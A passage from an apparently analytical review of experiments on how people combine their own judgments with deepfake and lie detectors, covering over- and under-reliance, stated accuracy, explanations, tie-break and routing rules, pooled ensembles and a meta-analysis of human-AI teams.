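Boyd and colleagues then replaced the detectors with prepared verdicts that were right either 90% or 10% of the time, and told participants that the verdicts came from an AI. Each version had 50 participants, who did not know how accurate the verdicts were. Participants shown the 90% accurate verdicts scored 63%, which is 27 points lower than if they had accepted every verdict. Those shown the 10% accurate verdicts scored 57%, about the same as people working alone.

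People had therefore noticed that one detector was better than the other without being told the right answers. They may have used the easy faces as a check. People working alone recognised 94% of the faces from one older generator and 90% from another as fake, so participants could tell whether the detector got those right. The hardest faces, from two versions of StyleGAN2, fooled people about three times in four. A good detector could help most with faces like these, but a reviewer who is sure such a face is real has the least reason to accept a verdict that it is fake.

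Checking a detector on easy items can also lead reviewers to trust it too much on harder ones, because it may recognise every crude fake but fail on the latest fakes.

### Switching to an algorithm's suggestion

Other experiments focus more on over-reliance. In *A (Mid)Journey Through Reality*, Casu, Guarnera and colleagues asked 746 people to tell AI-generated images from real photographs in five versions of a test. Accuracy ranged from 47.0% to 55.5%, close to guessing. Participants also received suggestions from an algorithm, and many changed their answers. They often did so even when the suggestion was wrong, according to IPLAB's *Human Behavior and Emerging Technologies*, a notice from the researchers' laboratory. In all five versions, suggestions influenced men more than women, by a quarter to two-thirds of a standard deviation.

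Casu and colleagues treat these changes as automation bias, a fair description of someone who stops looking at the picture once the algorithm has answered. But a person who is right half the time loses no accuracy on average by following an algorithm that is right 70% of the time, even though they adopt its mistakes. Frequent switching to wrong suggestions shows that people can't tell good suggestions from bad ones. Whether it lowers their overall accuracy depends on how often the suggestions are right.

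In one of the five versions, accuracy also fell by about 1.7% with each successive image. Casu and colleagues attribute this decline to fatigue, but it did not occur in the other four versions, so it may have had more to do with that set of images than with reviewing in general.

### Being told about false alarms

Reviewers often know something about a detector's error rate, usually because its maker has published one. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, tested how such a figure changes what people believe. They showed 400 people 32 faces with verdicts from each of two supposed detectors, one described as having a 3% false-alarm rate and the other a 30% rate. There was no detector, and the verdicts were right exactly half the time for both real and synthetic faces. Some participants had first read about crimes committed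 with deepfakes, to make the risk seem greater.

Because the verdicts carried no information, following them could neither raise nor lower accuracy on average. The experiment therefore measures trust, not whether advice helps. Zhou and colleagues found that people who learned that a detector often mistook real images for synthetic ones became more willing to believe it when it called an image real. These participants seem to have reasoned that a detector that so readily calls images synthetic must have a good reason when it calls one real.

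That reasoning is sound if both detectors are equally good at telling real from fake and differ only in their thresholds. With a sensitivity of 2, a detector with a 3% false-alarm rate catches 55% of fakes, and one with a 30% false-alarm rate catches 93%. If half the images are fake, 68% of the first detector's "real" verdicts are correct, compared with 91% of the second's. But the reasoning fails if both detectors catch the same share of fakes. If both catch 80%, the first detector's "real" verdicts are correct 83% of the time, compared with 78% for the second. A reviewer therefore needs to know more than the false-alarm rate to judge how far to trust a "real" verdict.

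Zhou and colleagues draw on research into how operators respond to automated alarms, which distinguishes acting on an alarm from staying calm when there is none. They cite a 2017 experiment by Chancey and others in which false alarms made people less likely to act on an alarm, while missed dangers made them less willing to trust the system when it gave no alarm. A reviewer may therefore learn to doubt a detector's flags and still accept everything it clears, or the reverse.

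### Rejected accusations

The clearest case of under-reliance comes from lie detection, where, as with synthetic media, people perform close to chance and software can do better. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 373 people. Each person read ten short accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation, and half of the accounts contained lies. Each account came with an AI verdict on a scale from certainly deceptive to certainly truthful, and participants answered on the same scale. About half the participants knew that the AI was 89% accurate, and the others knew that it was 54% accurate. As in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the researchers had made up the verdicts.

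People with the better AI scored 0.76 and the AI itself scored 0.90, meaning that people rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random true account 76% of the time and the AI did so 90% of the time. Loconte and colleagues sometimes call these scores accuracy, but they are not percentages of right answers. If people's answers follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, 0.76 corresponds to being right about 69% of the time. People with the weaker AI scored 0.57 and that AI scored 0.54, but the difference is not significant. Nobody judged the accounts without an AI, so the experiment can't show how much the better one helped.

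Most of the disagreement came when the AI called an account deceptive. In those cases, people shown the better AI's verdict placed their own answers an average of 17 points closer to "truthful" on a 100-point scale. When it called an account truthful, their answers were only 3 points closer to "deceptive" on average. With the weaker AI, the averages were 22 and 8 points.

Loconte and colleagues also report that people's answers were further from the AI's accusations the more confident those accusations were. Part of this is due to the scale, since someone who ignored the AI and always answered in the middle would be 5 points away from a hesitant verdict and 45 points away from a very confident one. But when the AI called an account truthful, the gap between people's answers and its verdict stayed about the same at every level of confidence, which suggests that people became surer along with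 it. The gap grew when the AI made an accusation, so its confidence seems to have influenced people much less in those cases.

Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest unless they have a strong reason for doubt, and that they know a false accusation can do harm. A teacher or a fraud investigator might hesitate to accuse someone for the same reasons. But people also agreed more with "authentic" than with "synthetic" verdicts when Boyd and colleagues showed them faces, a task that involved no accusation. A general tendency to call things real could produce this imbalance even if people had no fear of accusing the innocent.

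Loconte and colleagues discuss two earlier experiments with contrasting results. In one by Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021), software alone was right about 69% of statements, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its answers. In the other, by von Schenk and colleagues (2024), people who had no AI to consult were reluctant to accuse anyone. Those who asked to see an AI's predictions followed its accusations more often than those who were shown the predictions automatically. People who choose to consult a detector may already suspect something, or trust software more. A reviewer who must look at every flag may therefore react differently from one who runs a detector on an item that seems odd.

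### Which error costs more

The table compares the three experiments that measured people alone, a good detector alone, and the two together. The last column gives the share of the gap between people and the detector that closed once people saw its verdicts. The hotel reviews are from Lai and Tan.

| Material | People alone | Detector alone | Together | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
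| Deepfake videos | 66% | 80% | 73% | Half |
| Faces, accuracy not stated | 56% | 90% | 63% | A fifth |
| Faces, accuracy stated | 56% | 90% | 65% | A quarter |
| Hotel reviews, accuracy not stated | 51% | 87% | 62% | Just under a third |
| Hotel reviews, accuracy stated | 51% | 87% | 75% | Two-thirds |

If people had accepted every verdict, they would have closed the whole gap. The order of judgment and advice doesn't explain why they closed so little of it. They closed more of the gap on the videos, where they answered before seeing the verdict, than on the faces, where they saw it from the start, even though people who have already committed to an answer might be expected to resist advice more. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. For example, Boyd and colleagues' participants had to mark the part of the face that had convinced them. Someone who could see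 nothing wrong had nothing to mark, which may have discouraged them from accepting a verdict of "synthetic".

The figures that Berger and colleagues report for their ten data sets can be used to estimate how many errors people made by relying on the AI too little or too much. In about 21% of cases the person was wrong and the AI right, and people rejected the correct advice about two-thirds of the time, which led to roughly 14 wrong answers per 100 cases. In about 13% of cases the person was right and the AI wrong, and people accepted the wrong advice about a fifth of the time, which led to fewer than 3 wrong answers per 100 cases. Under-reliance therefore caused about five times as many errors as over-reliance, although only some of these data sets involve synthetic media.

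This ratio reflects the AI's 77% accuracy. On a new kind of fake, a detector may be wrong more often than the reviewer, and over-reliance then becomes the more harmful error, as with the videos of Kim and Putin. An organisation needs to know how accurate the detector is on current material before it can tell which error its reviewers should worry about.

Some organisations may also prefer missing a fake to making a false accusation, or the reverse. People who are reluctant to accept accusations, as Loconte and colleagues' participants were, protect the honest but miss more fakes.

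### Why the same people make both errors

The same reviewer can easily over-rely on a detector, by accepting its wrong verdicts, and under-rely on it, by rejecting its correct ones. When the two disagree, the reviewer has to guess which is wrong, usually with no evidence beyond the picture or recording they disagree about. Few reviewers later find out who was right. Reviewers who can't tell correct verdicts from wrong ones can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other.

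People also misjudge their own ability. After the task, Loconte and colleagues asked participants to compare themselves with the AI on a scale from 1 (the AI was better) to 10 (they were better). People who knew that their AI was 89% accurate gave an average of 5.95, slightly in their own favour. Those who rated themselves higher strayed further from its verdicts, but the correlation was moderate (0.34), so overconfidence explains only part of the under-reliance.

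The reviewer's own impression of an item probably determines which error they make. When a generated face looks convincingly real, the reviewer dismisses a correct warning. A blurry video gives the reviewer little to judge by, so they accept the detector's verdict even if it is wrong. The strength of the impression doesn't show whether the detector is right in either case. Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between good and poor performers in how they used advice, although poor performers had more to gain from accepting it.

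### What stated accuracy changes

Telling people how accurate a detector is could make them follow it more often whether it is right or wrong, or it could help them recognise its mistakes. Only the second effect would reduce both errors, which are accepting wrong verdicts and rejecting right ones. Boyd and colleagues tested this by telling groups of 50 people that a detector was 60% or 90% accurate, which was true for some groups and false for others. The study's figures for accuracy and agreement are enough to calculate how often people agreed with right verdicts and with wrong ones.

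| Detector's real accuracy | Accuracy people were told | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 63% | 45% |
| 60% | 90% | 67% | 48% |
| 90% | 60% | 64% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 67% | 51% |

Someone who ignored the detector and was right 56% of the time would agree with 56% of its right verdicts and 44% of its wrong ones. Every group agreed slightly more often than this. Participants who were told the higher accuracy figure agreed with right verdicts three or four points more often, and with wrong verdicts one to three points more often, whether or not the figure was true. This pattern would be expected if a higher stated accuracy made people more willing to follow the detector but no better at spotting its errors. However, the differences are small enough to be due to chance, especially for the 90% detector, which gave each participant only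 about two wrong verdicts.

Greater willingness to defer still helps when the detector is good. Lai and Tan's participants gained much more from being told a detector's accuracy than Boyd and colleagues' did, perhaps because their unaided judgments were closer to guesses, which made them more willing to defer. But a published accuracy can be wrong for the material being judged, and Boyd and colleagues' results suggest that people give a false figure about as much weight as a true one.

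*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports a similar effect in a national security task that involved identifying objects. People changed their answers more often when the researchers described the AI decision aid in terms that inspired confidence. Those who had done best in practice rounds did so about 20% of the time when the description inspired confidence and 16% when it inspired less. Those who had done badly changed their answers at about the same rate whatever the description.

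### What explanations change

In experiments, explaining why a detector flagged an item rarely helps reviewers judge whether the flag is correct. An explanation could in principle help more than an accuracy figure because it concerns the particular item. For example, if a detector flagged a portrait because of an odd reflection, a reviewer who knows that the room had two lamps could discount the flag.

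Boyd and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Their own results with heat maps and verdicts fit that pattern. Berger and colleagues looked at 16 versions of four tasks in which people received explanations, extra information about accuracy, or both. They found that these additions did not consistently improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad or change how much advice people took.

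Most of these explanations show what influenced the software, for example by highlighting words or colouring regions of an image. They help only reviewers who can judge for themselves whether those features should have influenced it. Experienced readers of machine-written text might be able to, but someone who can't distinguish a generated face from a photograph probably can't judge a heat map of that face.

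### What confidence displays change

Unlike a general accuracy figure, a probability for each item can show which verdicts deserve trust. It would have done this well on Groh and colleagues' 50 videos. The detector gave its answer a probability of at least 90% on 29 videos and was right on all of them. On the three videos it got wrong, the probability was between 70% and 77%.

People made poor use of this information. The per-video averages suggest that the paid participants alone would have been right on about five of the seven videos the detector was undecided on. A reviewer who judged those seven and accepted the detector's verdict on the rest would have scored about 45 out of 50, or 90%. That would have been synergy even against the 87% the detector could have reached by guessing at random on those seven. The advised participants, who could weigh each probability as they liked, scored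 73%.

The same rule can fail on unfamiliar material. It would have made the reviewer accept the fakes of Kim and Putin as real, and the detector's scores would have given no warning because they indicated high confidence.

Groh and colleagues propose, but did not test, telling reviewers which kinds of video the detector handles badly. For example, the detector was about 22 points worse at recognising real clips when they showed two people instead of one, while people did better on clips with two people. A reviewer who knew this could rely on their own judgement for those clips. However, when Cabrera and colleagues gave people notes on a detector's weak spots, the notes did not significantly help on the reviews they described. People who receive such warnings may therefore still need practice, with the right answers shown afterwards, to learn when to overrule a detector.

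## Studies that keep human and machine judgments separate

Reviewers who never see a detector's verdict cannot over-rely on it or reject it, so several groups of researchers have kept the two judgments separate. People rate a set of items without help, detectors score the same items, and a fixed rule combines the results into one decision. Most of this work is simulation, in which researchers take existing human judgments and calculate what each rule would have decided. This lets them test many rules on the same judgments, but the participants did not know how their answers would be used.

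### Two hundred people and 95 detectors

Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, describe how a US judge asked them for a deepfake of himself chopping wood. They swapped other people's faces into his video, and detection software failed to recognise the results as fake. They suspected that the software failed because the footage was too ordinary. The camera moved and zoomed, and the face was often small or partly hidden, whereas the videos researchers use to test detectors mostly show well-lit faces looking at the camera.

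The researchers compared people and detectors on two sets of 1,000 videos, half of them fake. The first set came from DF40, a standard benchmark based on YouTube footage, with fakes made by ten techniques. For the second, 100 volunteers filmed themselves at home doing everyday things such as drinking from a mug, and the researchers swapped the faces with a publicly available program. One hundred people judged the benchmark videos and another hundred judged the home videos. Each person watched 60, so each video received about six ratings. The 95 detectors were versions of 32 designs from the research literature. The researchers trained nearly every design three times, each time on a different collection of training data.

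Postiglione and colleagues combined the answers with a weighted vote. They converted each rating to a number between 0 (definitely authentic) and 1 (definitely a deepfake), and weighted each judge by accuracy on the other videos that judge had seen. They averaged the people's scores and the detectors' scores separately, then took the midpoint of the two averages so that 95 detectors would not outweigh six people. A result above 0.5 counted as "fake".

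| Judge | Benchmark video | Phone video |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Average detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Pooled people | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Pooled detectors | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| Hybrid of both pools | 94.1% | 92.4% |

On the benchmark, the hybrid beat pooled human judgments by five points and pooled detector judgments by seven, both larger gaps than chance would explain. On the phone videos, the hybrid was 0.4 points behind pooled human judgments, well within the margin of error of nearly two points. The detectors added no accuracy there, and the gain over a single viewer came entirely from asking more people.

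A signal detection model with bell-curve distributions fits both results. On the benchmark, pooled people had a sensitivity of about 2.4 and pooled detectors about 2.3, based on how well each pool ranked fakes above real videos. If their errors were independent, an ideal combination would be right about 95% of the time, close to the hybrid's 94.1%. On the phone videos, the sensitivities were about 2.9 and 0.7, so even an ideal combination would have improved on the people's accuracy by less than a percentage point.

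Giving such weak detectors half the vote did no harm, probably because their pooled score stayed near the middle of the scale. The score was on the wrong side of 0.5 for 39% of the phone videos, but seldom by much, so it rarely outweighed the human judgments.

### The same judgments under a worse rule

Postiglione and colleagues also had each group decide by simple majority vote, without ratings or weights. Under this rule, the hybrid was less accurate than people alone on both sets of videos. On the benchmark, the people's majority was right on 82.1% of videos and the detectors' majority on 76.7%, but the two together were right on only 71.9%. On the phone videos, adding the detectors' vote to the people's lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 59.7%.

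With only two votes, one from each group, a disagreement leaves a tie, and the other scores reported for this rule suggest that ties counted as "fake". The hybrid caught more than 99% of the benchmark fakes but also flagged about 56% of the real videos. An organisation that acts on any alarm, from a person or from software, would be using the same rule.

Averaging the ratings without weights was 92.5% accurate on the benchmark and 91.4% on the phone videos, almost as good as the weighted vote. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the graded ratings. The weights mainly helped the pool of detectors, raising its accuracy on the benchmark from 79.6% to 86.9%, because some detectors were much better than others. Setting the weights also requires videos from the same source as the suspect ones that are already known to be real or fake, which an organisation facing a new kind of fake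 does not have.

### Do people and detectors make different mistakes?

Postiglione and colleagues looked closely at confident errors, which are scores more than 0.7 away from the truth, such as 0.2 for a fake. The average person made a confident error on 19% of benchmark videos and 17% of phone videos, and the average detector on 28% and 32%. Pooling people's judgments cut their rate to 1.9% and 1.0%, and the hybrid made no confident errors.

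The pooled human judgments included 27 confident errors across the two sets, and 22 of these were fakes judged to be real. The pooled detector judgments included eight, all real videos flagged as fake. The two pools never made a confident error on the same video, and Postiglione and colleagues conclude that the errors were independent.

These numbers are too small to support that conclusion. With so few confident errors among almost 1,800 videos, the two pools would probably not have made one on the same video even if their errors were moderately related. Averaging also makes confident errors rarer, whatever their cause, because the hybrid can be off by 0.7 only if one pool is off by at least 0.7 and the other by at least 0.4.

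The majority votes are a better test because they produced many more errors. On the benchmark, the people's majority was wrong on 17.9% of videos and the detectors' majority on 23.3%. If these errors were independent, both majorities would be wrong on about 4.2% of videos; the reported figures imply 5.9%. On the phone videos, the corresponding figures are 4.3% and 5.0%. The errors therefore overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance, which supports the researchers' view better than their own test does.

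People leaned towards "real" and detectors towards "fake", which partly explains why they tended to go wrong on different videos. They also seem to have relied on different features. Noise, colour balance and contrast affected the detectors more consistently than they affected people. Exaggerated facial expressions made people less accurate on the phone videos but made the pooled detectors more accurate. However, all the measured features together explained at most 14% of the variation in accuracy.

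People's confidence was also a better indication of whether an answer was right than the detectors' confidence was. On the benchmark, people averaged 87% confidence when they were right and 74% when they were wrong, while the detectors averaged 85% and 81%. Unlike most earlier results on confidence, these figures compare individual answers rather than people. How confident people were in their ability before the test did not predict how well they did.

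### How far the video results carry over

All 95 detectors were academic designs, and none had been trained on home recordings. About a third had been trained on another part of the benchmark, which helps explain why the detectors did so much better on it than on the phone videos. A company with its own phone footage could train a detector that performs better on such footage. Choosing the best of the 95 would have helped little, since their accuracy on the phone videos clustered tightly around 54%.

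The viewers may have had an advantage in the phone test. The 1,000 clips came from only 100 homes, with five real clips and five fakes from each. Someone who watched 60 at random would have seen about a dozen homes more than once, often with a different face in the same room. A detector that examines one clip at a time cannot use that clue, and neither could a reviewer who receives a single suspect video. But the comparison of pools may favor the detectors, because it leaves out the roughly one-fifth of phone videos in which software could not find a face.

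Few organisations can afford to have six people watch every suspect video for half a minute each. If errors were independent and the rule for combining judgments were ideal, one average viewer would add about three points to the pooled detectors' score on the benchmark, compared with the seven that six viewers added. The study shows that a small crowd can improve on detectors, but it gives weaker support for adding one reviewer.

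### The tie-break rule against advised review

Berger and colleagues tested a tie-break rule that needs fewer people and uses a second person's answer only when the first disagrees with the AI. They simulated the rule by forming every possible pair of people who had judged each case without advice, then compared the results with the recorded answers of people who had seen the AI's advice. They used ten data sets containing about 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, covering skin cancer, colonoscopy, online reviews, news headlines, deepfake videos and predictions of whether offenders would be arrested again.

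The tie-break rule was more accurate in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. In four of them, the lead was small or uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero. The overall lead was 4.45 points, with a plausible range of 3.7 to 5.3 points.

The advantage came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, independent tie-breakers sided with it 71% of the time, while advised people adopted its answer 34% of the time. But tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answers less often than advised people did (47% compared with 80%). In 100 average cases, the first person and the AI would disagree on 34. Advised people would get about 17 of those right, and the tie-break rule about 21.

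At these rates, the tie-break rule beats advised review only if the AI is right in more than about 47% of its disagreements with people. In the ten data sets, it was right in roughly 60%. A detector could easily fall below 47% on media from an unfamiliar generator, and advised reviewers would then do better because they are reluctant to change their minds.

Berger and colleagues also compared the rule with the 16 versions of advised review that added explanations or accuracy figures. The rule did better than 11 of them, about as well as two, and worse than three. Those three all came from Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, where people alone scored 51%. In that study, advised people who knew the detector's accuracy beat the rule by six points.

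### What the tie-break rule costs

For the deepfake videos from Groh and colleagues' experiment, the rule needed an average of 1.42 people per video and was 4.6 percentage points more accurate than advised review. Every 100 videos would require 42 extra judgments and yield four or five more correct decisions, which is about nine extra judgments per additional correct decision. The rule would still be no better than the detector alone, so only an organisation that must involve a person would have reason to use it.

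People working under the rule also endorse more of the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than advised people and 17 points less accurate than people alone. If the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, the case is closed without a second person looking at it. Averaged over all cases, the rule makes up for this by accepting more correct verdicts, but an innocent student whose essay seems machine-written to both a teacher and a detector would get no further check.

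The rule also doesn't help when people are guessing. A tie-breaker with 51% accuracy does little better than chance, so the rule overturns the detector in about half of the disagreements where the detector is right. On the hotel reviews, the rule reached only about 69% accuracy, while the detector alone reached 87%.

Who the second person is matters a great deal. In five of the data sets, the same people judged cases with and without advice, and Berger and colleagues divided them into thirds by their accuracy without advice. The table shows the rule's lead over advised review in percentage points.

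| First person | Weak tie-breaker | Average tie-breaker | Strong tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Average | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Strong | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the best reviewers for disagreements, since they would see only a minority of cases. The figures probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers ranked people by the same unaided answers they then used in the simulation, so some "strong" tie-breakers had just been lucky on those cases. With a weak tie-breaker, the organisation would do better to show the first reviewer the advice.

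### Votes among people alone

Some of the gain in these studies comes from asking several people, and we can see how large that part can be when people vote without a detector. In *Crowd–powered Face Manipulation Detection*, Rathgeb, Nichols and colleagues (2022) asked 223 people to find manipulated photographs of faces. The manipulations were face swaps, blends of two people's faces, and retouching, so not all of them would count as deepfakes. In one task, people saw a real and a manipulated picture side by side. In the other, they saw a known example of each and then classified a third.

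Individuals were right 75.2% of the time on the first task and 62.8% on the second. Rathgeb and colleagues then drew 1,000 random groups of each size and combined their answers by majority vote. Groups of three were right 81.8% and 67.9% of the time, and groups of seven were right 86.9% and 72.2% of the time. If the seven people had made independent errors, they would have reached about 93% and 76%, so shared mistakes lowered the groups' accuracy by several points.

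Giving more weight to confident answers raised the seven-person scores slightly, to 87.8% and 73.0%. The scores fell when people who said they were experienced were given more weight, because self-reported experience was not correlated with accuracy.

A vote helps only on items that most people judge correctly. For *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro collected ten judgments on each of 96 videos in October 2025. Half came from AV-Deepfake1M, a collection of short clips, and half from the Trusted Media Challenge, whose clips last about a minute. Three-quarters of the videos had altered sound, pictures or both.

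On the short clips, individuals missed 55% of the manipulated videos and the majority vote missed 72%. On the longer clips, they missed 37% and 44%. Voting reduced false alarms from 22.5% to 8.3% in both sets, but each set had only 12 authentic videos, so 8.3% is a single video. Overall, the vote was less accurate than the average voter, at 44% compared with 53% on the short clips and 65% compared with 67% on the longer ones. This is partly because a large share of the videos were manipulated. With equal numbers of real and manipulated videos, the vote and the average voter would have been about equally accurate.

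Soprano and colleagues also tried giving more weight to people who did well on their other videos. This missed fewer manipulated videos (64% and 33% in the two sets) but increased false alarms to three of the 12 authentic videos in one set and two in the other. These differences were not statistically significant. No weighting could do much about a fake that nearly every viewer believed. A detector could help with such a fake if it responded to something viewers can't see or hear, as the pooled detectors did on Postiglione and colleagues' benchmark.

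Viewers who suspected a video often gave the wrong reason. In the longer clips with only the sound altered, 72% of the people who noticed a manipulation blamed the picture alone, and about 1% correctly blamed the sound alone. An organisation that asks reviewers to justify their flags should expect mistaken explanations for some correct flags.

### Sending only some items to people

With routing, people don't review items that software can handle. Ibsen, Nichols and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Face Image Manipulation Detection*, simulated this for identity checks, where an official compares a submitted photograph with a trusted picture of the same person. Their 787 participants judged up to 120 such pairs in two tests. The submitted photograph was manipulated in half the pairs in the first test and a quarter of those in the second. The algorithm was trained only on genuine pairs.

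| Method | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 65.5% | 65.3% |
| Algorithm | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Average of both scores, every image | 68.1% | 68.2% |
| Average of both scores, uncertain images only | 79.1% | 79.8% |
| Learned combination, every image | 79.0% | 84.8% |
| Learned combination, uncertain images only | 76.2% | 80.9% |

Ibsen and colleagues found that averaging a person's score with the algorithm's on every image gave results about seven points worse than the algorithm alone. Averaging the scores on only about a fifth of the images gave results four or five points better. They also trained a statistical model on data from one test to combine the two scores in the other. This model did best in the second test, but it needed a person to look at every image.

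In the routed version, Ibsen and colleagues got the best results when people saw only images that the algorithm had weakly flagged as manipulated. Under simple averaging, a person could clear such a flag but could not add one. Requiring a person to confirm doubtful flags led to the usual trade-off. In the first test, false alarms fell from 40% to about 25% of genuine images, but the share of manipulated images caught also fell, from 90% to about 83%.

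People may not have been needed for this gain. The algorithm flagged too many genuine images at its preset threshold of 0.5, and a stricter threshold might have cleared many of the same false alarms without human reviewers. In the second test, the algorithm was a weak baseline because accepting every photograph as genuine would also have scored 75%.

Ibsen and colleagues also tested whether choosing better performers helps. Unlike Berger and colleagues, they selected people on one test and measured them on the other. The top 5% from the second test scored 69.6% on the first, and the top 5% from the first scored 74.3% on the second. These scores were about four and nine points above the average participant's, but still below the algorithm's.

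### When to automate and when to delegate

Routing by a detector's confidence assumes that people do better than the detector on the items it is unsure about. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested this assumption in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Their participants judged whether factual statements were true or false, with help from probabilities produced by the language model GPT-4o. The study covers fact-checking, not synthetic media detection, but its method would work for any yes-or-no decision.

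Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and suppose that it is well calibrated. Following the AI is then right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the share of cases that people get right when they see x. The organisation should automate a case when

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and give it to a person otherwise. For example, suppose people who see an estimate of 95% are right 88% of the time, and people who see 60% are right 70% of the time. The first kind of case should go to the machine and the second to a person. An organisation can measure V(x) by showing people the AI's estimates on cases with known answers.

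In the first round of *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) found that when the AI was confident, people were much less accurate than it was and would have done better to follow it. In a second round, they tested five arrangements live, with a planned 2,000 participants each judging eight claims under each arrangement.

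In the most accurate arrangement, the AI decided the cases it was confident about, and people decided the rest after seeing its estimate. Hiding the estimate made no statistically significant difference, so nearly all the benefit of combining people and AI came from dividing the cases between them rather than from showing people the estimate. Showing it did help when people had to make every decision, and a simple three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the full probability.

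Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how accurate a statistical model would be if it combined the AI's estimate with people's own probability judgments. The model was about as accurate as the best routing arrangement, so collecting a human judgment on every case and merging it with the machine's would have gained little on this task.

According to the researchers' analysis, people underused the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, not because they distrusted the AI. They also made less effort when they saw a confident estimate, but this had little effect on the quality of their judgments.

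Agarwal and colleagues used their measurements to estimate the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They estimated that the best arrangement would send far fewer claims to people than with GPT-4o, though still a substantial share, and would be only negligibly more accurate than automating everything.

The method depends on calibrated estimates, which deepfake detectors often don't produce on new material. Postiglione and colleagues recommend using detectors for screening and sending uncertain or high-stakes videos to people, a design they did not test. On their own phone videos, the detectors' confidence averaged 81.5% when they were right and 79.8% when they were wrong, so it was almost useless for choosing which videos needed a person. Pooled human judgments were right on about 93% of those videos and pooled detector judgments on 61%, so sending all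 of them to people would have been better.

### Which designs people have tried live

Only the fact-checking arrangements in these studies ran live. Postiglione, Berger, Ibsen, Rathgeb, Soprano and their colleagues all combined answers afterwards. Their participants judged on their own, without knowing that a detector or another person would share the decision.

Live reviewers might behave differently. A tie-breaker would know that a person and a detector had disagreed, and might examine the item more closely or treat it as suspicious. The first reviewer might take less care, knowing that a second person would settle any disagreement. Tie-breakers might also learn the detector's verdict from a colleague or from how the software presents the case, which would turn the arrangement back into advised review.

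The fact-checking experiment gives some reason to trust predictions made from earlier data. Agarwal and colleagues used the first round to predict the accuracy of all five arrangements, and the live results were within 1.6 percentage points of those predictions. But the software divided the work, and each person worked alone for a short session. The experiment did not test how colleagues who know one another's habits would share decisions over months, or how they would respond to a queue in which almost everything is authentic.

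## What pooled results and medical screening show

Experiments on synthetic media are too few and too varied to show what a typical reviewer adds. Many more studies have examined people working with AI in other fields, and those in medicine include trials with real patients.

### The average result

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three research databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only papers that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These papers described 106 experiments, many of which tested several versions of a task or scored it in several ways, giving the researchers 370 comparisons to pool.

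The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as accuracy or the quality of a text, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation among participants, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 would be a loss of 2.3 points.

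| Person and AI together, compared with | Comparisons | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people in the experiments did better with AI than alone, but the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The size of this loss depends on which tasks researchers studied. The AI was the better judge in two-thirds of the comparisons, and if each side had been better in half of them, the average loss would have been close to zero. The loss may also be slightly exaggerated where the two judges were about equally good, because the higher of two measured scores is often higher partly by chance.

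### Why the better judge matters

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results mostly concern advised review. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with the hotel reviews and bird photographs but did not test it directly.

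The losses would occur even without this effect, because weak reviewers who take advice at the average rates in *Beyond AI advice* overturn many of a strong detector's correct verdicts.

The gains are harder to explain. At the same rates, a person who is right 80% of the time gains at most about two percentage points from a less accurate AI, but a g of 0.46 would be nearly five points if the standard deviation were 10 points. People who outperformed the AI therefore seem to have been better than average at judging its advice, as the hypothesis predicts.

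But *Beyond AI advice* found no systematic difference in how good and poor performers used advice. The two findings are compatible if skill at using advice depends more on the task than on the person. Someone who can see a bird's markings clearly can also tell when the AI has named the wrong species. An organisation that picks its most accurate reviewers may therefore get people who make fewer mistakes themselves but are no better at spotting the detector's mistakes.

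### How much the average can predict

Vaccaro and colleagues attribute 97.7% of the variation in results to real differences between experiments and the rest to chance in who took part. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread they estimated, 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and 1.9, and about four in ten are positive. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor guide to the effect in any particular newsroom or bank.

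Averages for subgroups don't show whether a human reviewer helps or harms detection of synthetic media either. Tasks with two possible answers, like most detection tasks, showed a loss of 0.53. Image tasks showed a gain of 0.07 and video tasks a loss of 0.03, but neither was distinguishable from zero, and only eight comparisons involved video. Simpler kinds of AI showed a loss of 0.59, while deep learning, which most current detectors use, showed almost none.

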